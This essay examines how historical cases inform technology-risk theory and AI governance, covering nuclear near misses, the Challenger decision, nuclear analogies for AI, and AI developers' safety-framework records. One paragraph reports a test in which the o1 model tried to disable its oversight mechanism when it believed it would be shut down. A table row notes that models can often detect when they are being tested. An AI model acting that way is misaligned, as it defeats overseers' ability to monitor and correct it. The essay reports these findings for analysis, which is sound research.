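Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed normal accidents theory after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he stressed two features of dangerous technologies, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene.

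At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the controls sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators didn't realise they were losing water and cut back the emergency supply. Perrow argued that systems that are both interactively complex (their parts can affect each other in unexpected ways) and tightly coupled (a failure in one part spreads quickly to others) will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, not because he thought they were frequent.

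High reliability theory came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organisations with good safety records, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. They credited these records to leaders who put safety first, back-up systems (redundancy), constant training, learning from errors, and a culture in which staff act safely without supervision. Sagan, quoted in UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023), describes this as the optimistic view that "extremely safe operations are possible" even with extremely hazardous technologies.

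*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the Berkeley findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason to agree is that air traffic controllers can often loosen the coupling by delaying take-offs or leaving more space between aircraft. The operators of a reactor or a missile warning system may not have that option.

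Safety culture is also hard to test as a cause. Silbey (2009) observes that since the 1990s a damaged safety culture has become a familiar explanation for technological failures, while sociologists who study disasters are more sceptical. If the accident is the only sign that the culture was bad, the explanation can never be proved wrong. A researcher needs to judge the culture from other evidence, such as how staff reported minor errors, before looking at the accident record. Normal accidents theory has a similar weakness, because it predicts an accident but not when it will happen, so its supporters can always say that the accident is still to come.

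### A hard case for normal accidents theory

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan avoided this problem by asking what each theory implies about daily work inside an organisation. The table gives the main differences.

| Subject | What high reliability theory predicts | What normal accidents theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other goals, such as readiness for war |
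| Back-up systems | They catch failures | They add connections through which failures can spread, and they encourage people to take risks |
| Training and discipline | Staff respond well to surprises | Nobody can practise for an event that nobody has imagined, and loyal staff may hide errors |
| Learning | People find the cause of an error and remove it | Fear of blame distorts reports, and similar errors happen again |

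He chose American nuclear forces because they seemed an unlikely place to find normal accidents. The people in charge had a strong reason to prevent an accidental war, since it could kill them along with everyone else. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, had plenty of money and could discipline and isolate its staff far more than a company could. If back-ups and training did not prevent dangerous failures there, they are unlikely to do so in organisations with less money and weaker reasons to avoid accidents.

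Nuclear forces are a least-likely case for the claim that even rich, disciplined and highly motivated organisations have safety failures. But they are also complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expects failures under those conditions, so they are not a least-likely case for the claim that complexity and tight coupling cause the failures. To test that claim, a researcher would need to compare them with an equally disciplined organisation that ran a simpler technology.

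### A bear, a test tape and a bomber

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and mistook it for a person. Officers had warned of Soviet saboteurs, so he fired at it, and the alarm went off. At an air base in Wisconsin, the linked alarm wrongly gave the signal for war, and pilots ran to their aircraft. An official drove onto the runway to stop them.

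The guard, the linked alarms and the waiting pilots were all sensible precautions, but the link between them created the danger, as normal accidents theory predicts. High reliability theory can explain why the fighters did not take off, since it predicts that well-trained people on the spot will correct errors, but it gives little reason to expect that a precaution against sabotage would nearly launch them.

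Three days later, staff at an American radar station picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone started a test tape that simulated a missile attack. They reported a missile heading for Florida. The report reached air defence headquarters in Colorado, and officials realised the mistake only when no explosion followed. Neither the satellite nor the tape was dangerous on its own. In November 1979 a simulated attack again appeared on the screens of the American warning system as if it were real. Effective learning should have prevented this kind of repetition, although the equipment had changed in the intervening 17 years and the fault was not exactly the same.

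The third incident is the best evidence about back-ups. By the 1960s the United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling nearby so that, if communications with the station failed, the crew could report whether the base was still there. On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of one of these bombers, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs. The crew bailed out near the base, and the empty aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles away. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

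If the aircraft had hit the station, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, just as in a Soviet attack. A bomber meant to prevent a false alarm could therefore have caused a convincing one, which supports the prediction about back-ups in the last column of the table.

However, it does not show that the bomber made a false alarm more likely overall. In November 1961, headquarters lost contact with Thule because of a fault at a relay station in Colorado through which supposedly separate lines all passed. The crew of a bomber in the area confirmed that nobody had attacked the base. The incident partly supports each theory, because the back-up lines shared a weakness that planners had overlooked, but the back-up aircraft worked as intended.

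### Whether near misses show danger or safety

None of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion. Supporters of high reliability theory can credit the safeguards, while supporters of normal accidents theory can credit luck. If both theories can explain every near miss, near misses can't help us choose between them.

The lack of an accidental explosion doesn't settle the argument. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of having none from 1945 to 1993 would still have been about 62 per cent. If the annual risk had been ten times smaller, the figure would have been about 95 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, even though the two risks differ by a factor of ten. UNIDIR makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence with the example of a turkey, whose long experience of regular meals is a poor guide to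 whether it will survive Thanksgiving.

Researchers can learn more by asking what stopped each sequence of events, and by deciding beforehand what would count as a safeguard. In Wisconsin a person intervened, which gives high reliability theory some support. The false missile report is harder to count as a success. Officials learned the truth because the predicted explosion never came, and waiting for an explosion is a safeguard only if nobody reacts first. At Thule nobody was steering the bomber, so where it crashed was a matter of chance.

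These details count against a strong version of high reliability theory, under which good organisation would have removed the ways a disaster could happen. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a disaster was. To estimate that, one would also need to know how often things went right, which someone who read only the files on close calls would miss. Things often did go right. Around the time of the Cuban crisis, Strategic Air Command's bombers flew some 20 million miles on alert without a reported accident.

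Sagan concluded that redundancy, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe, and that cover-ups and political manoeuvring had limited what anyone learned from the incidents. The evidence supports this well. He also concluded that a serious accident would eventually happen unless the United States radically changed its nuclear posture. A few near misses can make that forecast plausible, but they can't show whether to expect the accident in ten years or a thousand.

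Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, two of the Berkeley researchers, argued in 1994 that Sagan had misstated their theory. If the theory only describes how some organisations achieved good records, failures elsewhere don't refute it. But then it gives no assurance that another organisation will be safe if it uses the same methods, and the theory attracts people in charge of dangerous technologies because of that assurance.

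### Why Vaughan gave up her first explanation

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in the cold forecast for the next morning. They wanted a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C). A joint leaked hot gas, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

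A presidential commission found that NASA had flown with damaged O-rings for years and was under great pressure to keep to its schedule, and that managers had apparently broken rules about reporting problems. The press concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this explanation the "amoral calculator" model, in which people break rules whenever they expect to gain more than they lose.

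In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that she chose *Challenger* as an example of misconduct. Misconduct, as she defined it, required broken rules, so checking for violations was in effect a hoop test of her explanation. She examined the three most controversial violations the commission had identified and found, more than a year into the project, that in all three cases the managers had done what NASA's rules required. She gave up the explanation and set out to reconstruct every decision about the boosters, starting in 1977.

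Several documents that had looked damning meant something else in context:

- After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before each remaining flight that year. Commission members thought he had ignored a ban on flying. At NASA a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that allowed an exception after the review.
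- The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters. The commission had asked only for the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and a 1981 document, "The Acceptable Risk Process", that told engineers to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable before every launch.
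- According to the commission, a NASA technician named Leon Ray had called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. He had actually written that making "no change" was unacceptable, and he then listed ways to fix the design. He later joined the team that carried them out.
- In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo of a "catastrophe". NASA used that word as an official category for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts belonged to the same category as the boosters.

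The reading of Boisjoly's memo is the least convincing of these. In the memo he also described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hardly bureaucratic language, and he sent it to a vice-president of his own company. NASA staff's normal use of the word "catastrophe" is weak evidence of what a Thiokol engineer meant by it when he wrote privately to his superiors.

Vaughan has better evidence in the charts that recommended earlier launches. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had drawn up those charts themselves, and both Ray and Boisjoly had agreed before the launch decision that the boosters were an acceptable risk. If managers had been overruling worried engineers for years, the charts should show the disagreement. The engineers who opposed the launch had also once caused a two-month delay, and NASA had already postponed *Challenger* three times, so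 keeping to the schedule did not always take priority.

### How exceptions became normal

Vaughan called her new explanation the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept repeated departures from a standard until the departures become the standard. When engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, they first treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, found a cause that seemed specific to that flight, and judged the risk acceptable. If the next flight went well, their decision became a precedent. When slightly worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

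This explanation also includes pressure to launch, but the pressure affected what people noticed as well as what they chose. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a sunken booster cost much more than a worn O-ring. The organisation's structure also hid the problem from outsiders. Before each launch, engineers at the lowest level of review spent a day arguing over thick packets of charts. At the highest level, the review took ten minutes and covered two pages, which left out the doubts.

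The shuttle's joints also had a back-up. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, notes that the engineers thought the joints were safe because a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. That fits the prediction that back-ups encourage people to take risks. Vaughan thought the disaster could be classed as a normal accident, but Perrow did not. Perrow's view seems closer to his own definition of a normal accident, since engineers had known about the failing part for years and it did not take a surprising combination of faults to destroy the shuttle.

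On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. The Thiokol engineers had divided up their charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA managers found errors that undermined the argument. Gas had even leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol then left the line to talk privately, and its managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. The engineers still objected, but people at the other two sites did not know this, and the engineers were unaware that people there had expected the launch to be stopped.

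After the disaster, two investigators compared temperature with damage for every launch and found a clear link. The engineers had the data but had never made the comparison. If managers had seen it and launched anyway, the gambling explanation would be much stronger.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

Meiksins accepts most of Vaughan's argument but thinks she concludes too much from the fact that managers followed the rules. This is a serious objection to her test, because a manager who knowingly took a terrible risk could also have filled in the waiver correctly. Meiksins adds that Vaughan had limited access to what happened inside Thiokol. The company's recommendation against launching was extremely unusual, which suggests that its engineers may have been more worried beforehand than the records show.

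Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that "mistake" is the wrong word for a disaster with so many deliberate choices behind it. NASA chose Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last of four for engineering, and Vaughan herself writes that top officials purposely weakened the internal safety system. These choices show that senior people put cost ahead of safety, but not that the managers on the January 1986 teleconference expected the joint to fail. Vaughan also blames senior officials and politicians for creating the pressure, though she finds no intent to do harm.

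Allinson also recalls that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, whereas Feynman's estimate was about 1 in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If Feynman was right, there was still about a 79 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed, so their success was only weak evidence of safety. The engineers' reasoning therefore looks poor, but it fits Vaughan's account, in which they sincerely treated each safe return as evidence of safety.

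Some of the people involved also disagreed with Vaughan. She sent her draft to those she had interviewed, and she reports that only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project and opposed the launch, published his own account in 2009. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) says that his understanding of the launch differs somewhat from Vaughan's. Adamczyk's (2011) review of McDonald's book, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, describes a misinformation campaign by some people at NASA and Thiokol that nearly hid the causes of the disaster. People who fear blame may lie about an honest mistake, so lies told afterwards are only weak evidence that managers knew of the danger beforehand. They are a better reason to distrust the managers' later interviews, including some that Vaughan relied on.

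The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book came out, offered a further test of her theory. A piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch and damaged the wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and Vaughan quotes the shuttle programme manager's comment that "we were comfortable with it". The resemblance to *Challenger* supports her theory, but both accidents happened at the same agency. *NASA Revisited* describes how Vaughan joined the official investigation and wrote a chapter of its report, so the report does not independently confirm her theory.

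Many organisations probably tolerate small exceptions for years without a disaster, and studies that begin with a disaster leave these organisations out. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which she describes as her negative case because the system mostly gets things right (Vaughan 2024). Comparing it with cases that ended in disaster could show whether controllers accept fewer exceptions or notice them sooner.

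### The need for routine records

Both studies needed more than the records of the most important decisions. President Kennedy's tapes are an excellent source on how he handled the missile crisis, but not on a faulty alarm in Wisconsin. Sagan needed formerly classified archives to find the close calls. A researcher who had only the record of the *Challenger* telephone conference would see managers overrule engineers and might well conclude that the managers had gambled. But the charts from earlier flights show that the same engineers had accepted damage to the same part.

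The commission had demanded every NASA document about the boosters and deposited them in the National Archives. This gave Vaughan more than 122,000 pages, along with transcripts of 160 interviews. She also used a freedom of information request to get the risk assessments for every launch. The commission had three months and searched the documents by keyword. Of the fifteen working engineers who had taken part in the telephone conference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify.

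The collection exists because a president ordered an inquiry after seven people died. Without a disaster, a researcher who wants the same kind of records from an organisation such as an airline or an AI developer usually has to ask the organisation for them.

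## Whether findings from past technologies apply to AI

To predict from history how an AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) will respond to a warning from its own scientists, a researcher has to infer that a mechanism operated in a past case and that the same mechanism will operate in AI. Records from the past case can support the first inference, but the second also depends on facts about AI. Even if DuPont had opened every file on its 1986 decision, those files would not be enough to support the second inference.

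Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure that expected regulation led DuPont to accept limits, and thinks that a mechanism confirmed at DuPont has a 50 per cent chance of working on an AI developer. The probability that both are true is 45 per cent. If a new document made the researcher 99 per cent sure about DuPont, the combined probability would rise only to about 50 per cent. At that point, the researcher would learn more from studying AI developers than from reading more of DuPont's files.

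### What must hold for a mechanism to work again

A scope condition is a circumstance that must hold for a theory to apply. DuPont expected strict American rules, hoped to profit from substitutes, and wanted limits that also bound its foreign competitors. An AI developer might expect strict rules but have no safer product that customers would pay more for, so one part of the DuPont mechanism would be missing. The developer might still limit its work for another reason, because different causal paths can lead to the same outcome (equifinality). The nuclear physicists of 1939–40, for example, seem to have acted without any threat of regulation.

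Beach and Pedersen warn that different mechanisms can link the same cause to the same outcome. Both the Asilomar biologists and DuPont's managers expected the government to step in, and both accepted limits. At Asilomar this expectation helped a divided meeting agree, while at DuPont it led managers to see a future market for expensive substitutes. A researcher who recorded only "threat present, limits accepted" would count these as two successes for one theory. But the two mechanisms lead to different predictions about AI, because the first requires a community small enough to reach an agreement that everyone follows, and the second requires a firm that can gain from the limits.

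Beach and Pedersen therefore propose extending a finding one similar case at a time. A researcher who had traced the DuPont mechanism would look for it next at another CFC producer, then at a maker of some other hazardous chemical, and only later in an industry that sells software. If the mechanism fails in one case, the differences between that case and the last success suggest the scope condition. This is slow, and judging which cases are similar already requires some idea of which features matter. There are many cases to try, at least for claims about international rules. KHK RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that major inventions have prompted calls for new international laws and organisations ever since the telegraph, which got an international union in 1865.

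### How writers on AI use nuclear history

Many writers apply lessons from nuclear weapons directly to AI without considering intermediate cases. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do this. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checked their reference lists for more. She kept works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory or made no recommendations about AI. The review may therefore have excluded studies that found nothing in nuclear history worth recommending, which would make the comparison look somewhat more useful than it is.

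The works fall into four problem areas:

- how scientists and governments first dealt with a powerful new technology;
- how rival states can avoid war or a dangerous race;
- which international institutions and agreements might help;
- how a government should regulate safety at home.

Hatz argues that critics who stress the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of how the comparison is used. People also use it to borrow concepts, to warn against repeating failures, and to widen the range of options considered. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons as closely as copying a nuclear policy would.

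That is a good defence of the comparison, but most of these uses don't test a theory. One proposal in the review, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts the idea from nuclear deterrence that each side holds back because the other could destroy it. Under this proposal, a state that tried to dominate others with superhuman AI would risk attacks on its computing infrastructure. The concept may describe the situation well, but Cold War deterrence is not evidence that any state would attack a rival's data centres.

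A historical case has to meet only a very modest test to widen the options. American officials seriously considered giving up their atomic monopoly, which refutes the claim that no great power would ever consider such a thing. But this is weak evidence of how likely a government is to consider it again, or to go through with it.

The warnings depend on causal claims, so they need testing. Hatz reports one study's argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would lock in one country's lead, and that rivals will reject other proposals that do the same. But the plan's failure gives this argument little support, because it had several causes that would each have been enough. Toby Ord's argument from the Manhattan Project is stronger. Soviet spies stole atomic secrets from the project even though it had very tight wartime security, which should have made secrets easier to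 keep. Ord concludes that an AI project with similar security would not stay far ahead of its rivals for long, and so should not leave its safety research until the end. This conclusion depends on AI secrets being about as easy to steal and use as atomic ones were. They may be easier, since a thief can copy software exactly.

Hatz also says it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but discovering this requires knowing why the policy succeeded. Someone who says that inspections would fail because AI is software assumes that they worked for nuclear energy because uranium is a physical material. Of the 43 works, she names six that analyse particular nuclear cases or treaties in detail, including those by Ding, Grace, and Zaidi and Dafoe.

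### Which differences would break which mechanisms

Zaidi and Dafoe published their list of differences between AI and early nuclear technology in March 2021. Such differences are easy to list, but one matters only if it removes a step from a causal mechanism that someone wants to apply to AI. Some of the differences they listed have also changed since then.

**Private development.** Vannevar Bush and the other advisers who wanted international control had to persuade only a few officials, because the American government already owned the bombs and plants it would be giving up. A president who wanted to hand AI development to an international body would first have to take control of it from companies that could lobby and sue. This difference doesn't affect mechanisms that researchers found in private industry, such as DuPont's. Governments have become more involved since 2021. *Historical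 Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes American export controls on the hardware needed to train advanced models, and the European Union has passed an AI law. But companies still build the models, so the American government still does not own the technology it would be giving up.

By 1946 people knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe thought future technologies might not cause such visible harm before governments tried to control them. If so, public fear could not push officials to consider radical proposals as it did after Hiroshima. This would not affect mechanisms that start from predicted harm, such as the forecasts from the models DuPont's scientists ran in 1986.

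The evidence of danger from AI has become more concrete, however. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. They also describe an experiment in which testers led an earlier model, o1, to believe it was being watched and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. In 5 per cent of cases, it tried to deactivate the oversight mechanism. Results like these may convince officials, but they are less likely than a ruined city to frighten the public. Real incidents involving AI are a better test of public reaction than either finding.

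**Verification.** States can detect one another's nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, which helps agreements last because each side expects to find out if the other cheats. This fails if nobody can tell what software a data centre is running. Since 2021, researchers have tried to get round the problem by focusing on chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. Hatz reports one argument that this could make cheating about as manageable as in nuclear arms control. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, controls on new chips can't retrieve the copy. So verification might work for training new models but not for stopping the spread of existing ones.

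The atomic negotiations followed a catastrophic war that the two main powers had fought as allies. This probably made ministers more willing to listen to extraordinary proposals, and that effect is weaker without such a war. Other conditions at the time made agreement harder. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and that their interests were less opposed. The second point looks less secure now. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear-security organisation, strategic competition has derailed official Chinese-American engagement on nuclear security, even though the two governments have a clear common interest in it.

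The table covers four other differences.

| Difference in the 2021 list | Mechanism it would weaken | What later work suggests |
|---|---|---|
| States kept nuclear technology secret, while AI was more public | Secrecy damages policymaking and trust | Bommasani and colleagues find developers opaque in key areas, so this mechanism may now apply to AI |
| AI has lower barriers to entry | A few states limit the spread of a technology | Vermeer thinks both technologies demand extremely high levels of technology and expertise |
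| Bombs and reactors are not adaptive systems | Tests reveal a danger before use | Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect a test, so results may understate the danger |
| Nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack | Rivals stop racing and work together to prevent spread | Hatz reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other |

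Both views of the barriers to entry can be right, because training a leading model is very expensive but using a released one is not. The last row may matter most for proposals to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If extra AI capability keeps bringing an advantage, the leading states may never reach the point where they would rather stop others than overtake each other.

### How policy reports use history

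Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people already want to apply their governance models to AI, but also because they differ from one another. He concludes that the nuclear model might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on controllable physical assets. The internet model might suit AI that poses little risk, and the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is accessible but dangerous. He is wary of the encryption model because the American government tried and failed to stop encryption software from spreading.

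These conditions are more useful than a general claim that AI is like nuclear weapons, but four technologies are too few to show which conditions matter. Nuclear technology has high barriers to entry and requires physical materials that governments can control. Encryption has neither feature, so comparing the two can't separate the features' effects. Vermeer's history of encryption suggests that controls on it also failed because American free-speech protections put their legal basis in doubt, an obstacle that would not exist in every country.

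Vermeer's comparison within genetic engineering is closer. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium before Asilomar, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies, in breach of his country's rules. Vermeer credits the earlier success to shared norms and agreement about the risks in a fairly small community. The community's size might explain much of the difference, even if norms were just as strong in 2018. If each laboratory had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a pause, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10 per cent with 100 laboratories and 95 per cent with 3,000. Counting the laboratories able to do each experiment would help separate the two explanations.

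*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and concludes that verification is essential. It contrasts the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate, which can inspect, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections and failed to detect a secret Soviet programme. But it also reports that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that inspectors then confirmed the violation. To show that inspections prevented violations, a researcher would need evidence that governments gave up plans to cheat because they expected inspectors to catch them.

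The California report by Bommasani and colleagues bases its case for independent checks on moments in the history of tobacco and oil when regulation might have changed the outcome. This is closer to process tracing than a list of similarities is. The report says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives or incentives of tobacco and oil companies. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that specify which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Given the caveat about motives, the mechanism applied to AI no longer includes a wish to deceive, but it still includes a company that knows more about a hazard than outsiders do.

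The tobacco and oil cases support independent testing less well than they seem to. Independent scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the oil companies' climate projections agreed with those of academics. Governments had good independent evidence, but companies persuaded people to doubt it. An independent assessor might have helped by speaking with more authority, although the 1964 Surgeon General's report on smoking, which had that authority, led at first only to a weak warning on cigarette packets. AI developers have the fullest information about their own models, and outsiders often can't reproduce it. The case for independent testing is therefore stronger for AI, because it would supply information that is much scarcer than it was for tobacco and oil.

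The report mentions two other differences that make these cases harder to apply to AI. A country can regulate cigarettes fairly well within its borders, but computing crosses borders. Smokers who learn of the danger can also quit, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole, so telling consumers about AI's risks would protect them less than such information protected smokers.

It is also unclear whether using history leads to better policy. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe a workshop that combined history with backcasting, in which people imagine a future and work out how to reach it. They call the workshop an initial exploration and recommend designing later ones to measure what the history adds. For example, organisers could give historical cases to only some of the groups, then ask judges to rate all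 the plans without knowing which groups had the cases.

### Sharing AI safety methods with a rival

Ding's finding that complex nuclear safety technology needs established cooperation between engineers is a good one to try on AI. It is specific, and states such as the United States and China may want each other's AI systems to be safe for the same reason that they want each other's warheads to be. For even the cautious version that the American record supports to apply to AI, four conditions should hold:

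- the government wants its rival to have the safety method;
- written instructions are not enough to pass it on;
- explaining it could reveal something dangerous;
- the engineers who understand it will cooperate if the government asks.

The second and third conditions hold for some AI safety methods but not others. Researchers publish many methods, and a rival's engineers can read the papers and run the code without meeting anyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies three risks of cooperation: it could advance capabilities, leak sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to do harm. For example, tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon may involve national security information. The table shows roughly where Ding's condition would apply.

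| AI safety method | Would a document be enough? | What an explanation might reveal | Would trusted contacts matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard form for reporting accidents | Yes | Very little | Hardly |
| A published way to train models to refuse dangerous requests | Mostly | Little that is not already public | Probably not |
| A test for help with biological weapons | Only partly | Which steps are hardest and how to get past them | Yes |
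| Protection of model weights against theft | Only partly | Weak points in a developer's defences | Yes |

The fourth condition is less certain to hold for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. American warhead designers worked in government laboratories, while most engineers who understand the leading AI models work for companies that compete with one another. A company could refuse to share a method that its government wanted to share. If a transfer failed, a researcher would have to consider commercial secrecy as a rival explanation.

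Events since Ding's China case bear on the first condition. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises a Stanford programme, built on long relationships between scientists, that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as nuclear terrorism. The US and Chinese governments also opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. These contacts did not stop official engagement from breaking down, although NTI reports that experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. This is compatible with Ding's claim that complex technology cannot be shared without contacts, but it gives little reason to expect that meetings between AI scientists alone will make governments willing to share.

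Following Beach and Pedersen, a researcher would next test the finding on encryption, which, like AI, is mostly software and which governments also treat as a security matter. The researcher could then look for an AI case in which officials had given written approval to share something like the biological weapons test. If engineers with no earlier contact passed it on without revealing anything sensitive, Ding's condition would fail for that method. If they could not explain the test without giving away dangerous details, the condition would gain support. If the company refused to share it for commercial reasons, the question would remain open.

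## What evidence exists about AI developers' decisions

Suppose an AI developer finds in testing that a new model gives useful help with biological weapons, and releases it a month later with extra filters. To explain the release, a researcher needs to know when the result reached the executives, what other options they considered, and whether anyone tried to stop it. The company will probably publish something about the test and the filters. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn what happened in the weeks between, because they have nothing like the 122,000 pages Vaughan had on the shuttle's boosters.

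The table lists the main kinds of record available in late 2026. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and their results.

| Source | Who controls it | What it tends to leave out | Which links of a decision it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of safety frameworks | The developer | Drafts, objections and many of the changes | What the company had promised by a given date |
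| System cards | The developer | Unpublished tests, and how managers used the results | What the company knew when it released a model |
| Incident reports | The developer, sometimes with outside investigators | Earlier near misses and legal advice | The order of events and the first response |
| Court filings and sworn testimony | The parties, their lawyers and the judge | Legal advice, and matters that neither side wants to raise | Private discussions and stated motives |
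| Hearings and investigations | Legislators or regulators | Evidence that officials keep confidential | What the company told officials, and when |
| Former employees' statements | The speaker, within any confidentiality agreement | Meetings the speaker didn't attend | Warnings and objections inside the company |
| Press reports from unnamed sources | The source and the journalist | Who is speaking and why | Early leads on any link, but seldom proof |

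### Safety frameworks as dated evidence

Successive versions of developers' safety frameworks are the closest thing to an archive of their decisions, since they are dated and anyone can save a copy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered all but three of the known public versions from twelve developers, then traced twelve revisions commitment by commitment to check whether a reader would learn what had changed from the company's own account.

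Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed. These accounts did not clearly identify 252 of the 392 material changes, or 64 per cent. For 134 of the 252, they named the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it, and they didn't mention the other 118 at all. The share not clearly identified was 70 per cent for changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent for those that strengthened one.

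Zhu considers two explanations. One is what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which specialisation prevents anyone from seeing everything that has changed. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders rules that differ from what it does. Zhu thinks the difference between weakened and strengthened commitments fits decoupling better, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. Zhu also found that the accounts failed to identify 62 per cent of entirely new commitments. This makes decoupling less convincing, because a company trying to impress outsiders would presumably have advertised them. Drafts of the accounts would be better evidence. If an early draft listed a weakened commitment and a manager deleted the line, deliberate concealment would become much more likely.

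Zhu used versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do the first round of coding and to check it, and no other person coded the documents independently. This is awkward because Anthropic's framework is part of the sample, but Zhu published the codes with quotations so that others can check them.

The dated versions can also change or disappear. Companies replaced nine files with changed text under the same label or web address. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to a separate compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can compare the list with the texts. Researchers therefore need to save their own copies.

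*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the draft framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. In August, it published a final framework without them. This sequence is consistent with xAI dropping the thresholds because its own model had crossed them, but the company may have decided months earlier that they were poor measures of danger. The published versions and their dates can't show which explanation is right, though an internal message from before the Grok 4 tests could.

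### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he was back within a week. The board's only public reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Reuters soon reported, citing two unnamed people, that researchers had warned the directors about a powerful discovery, and that this was one of several grievances. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, but not the full report. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety.

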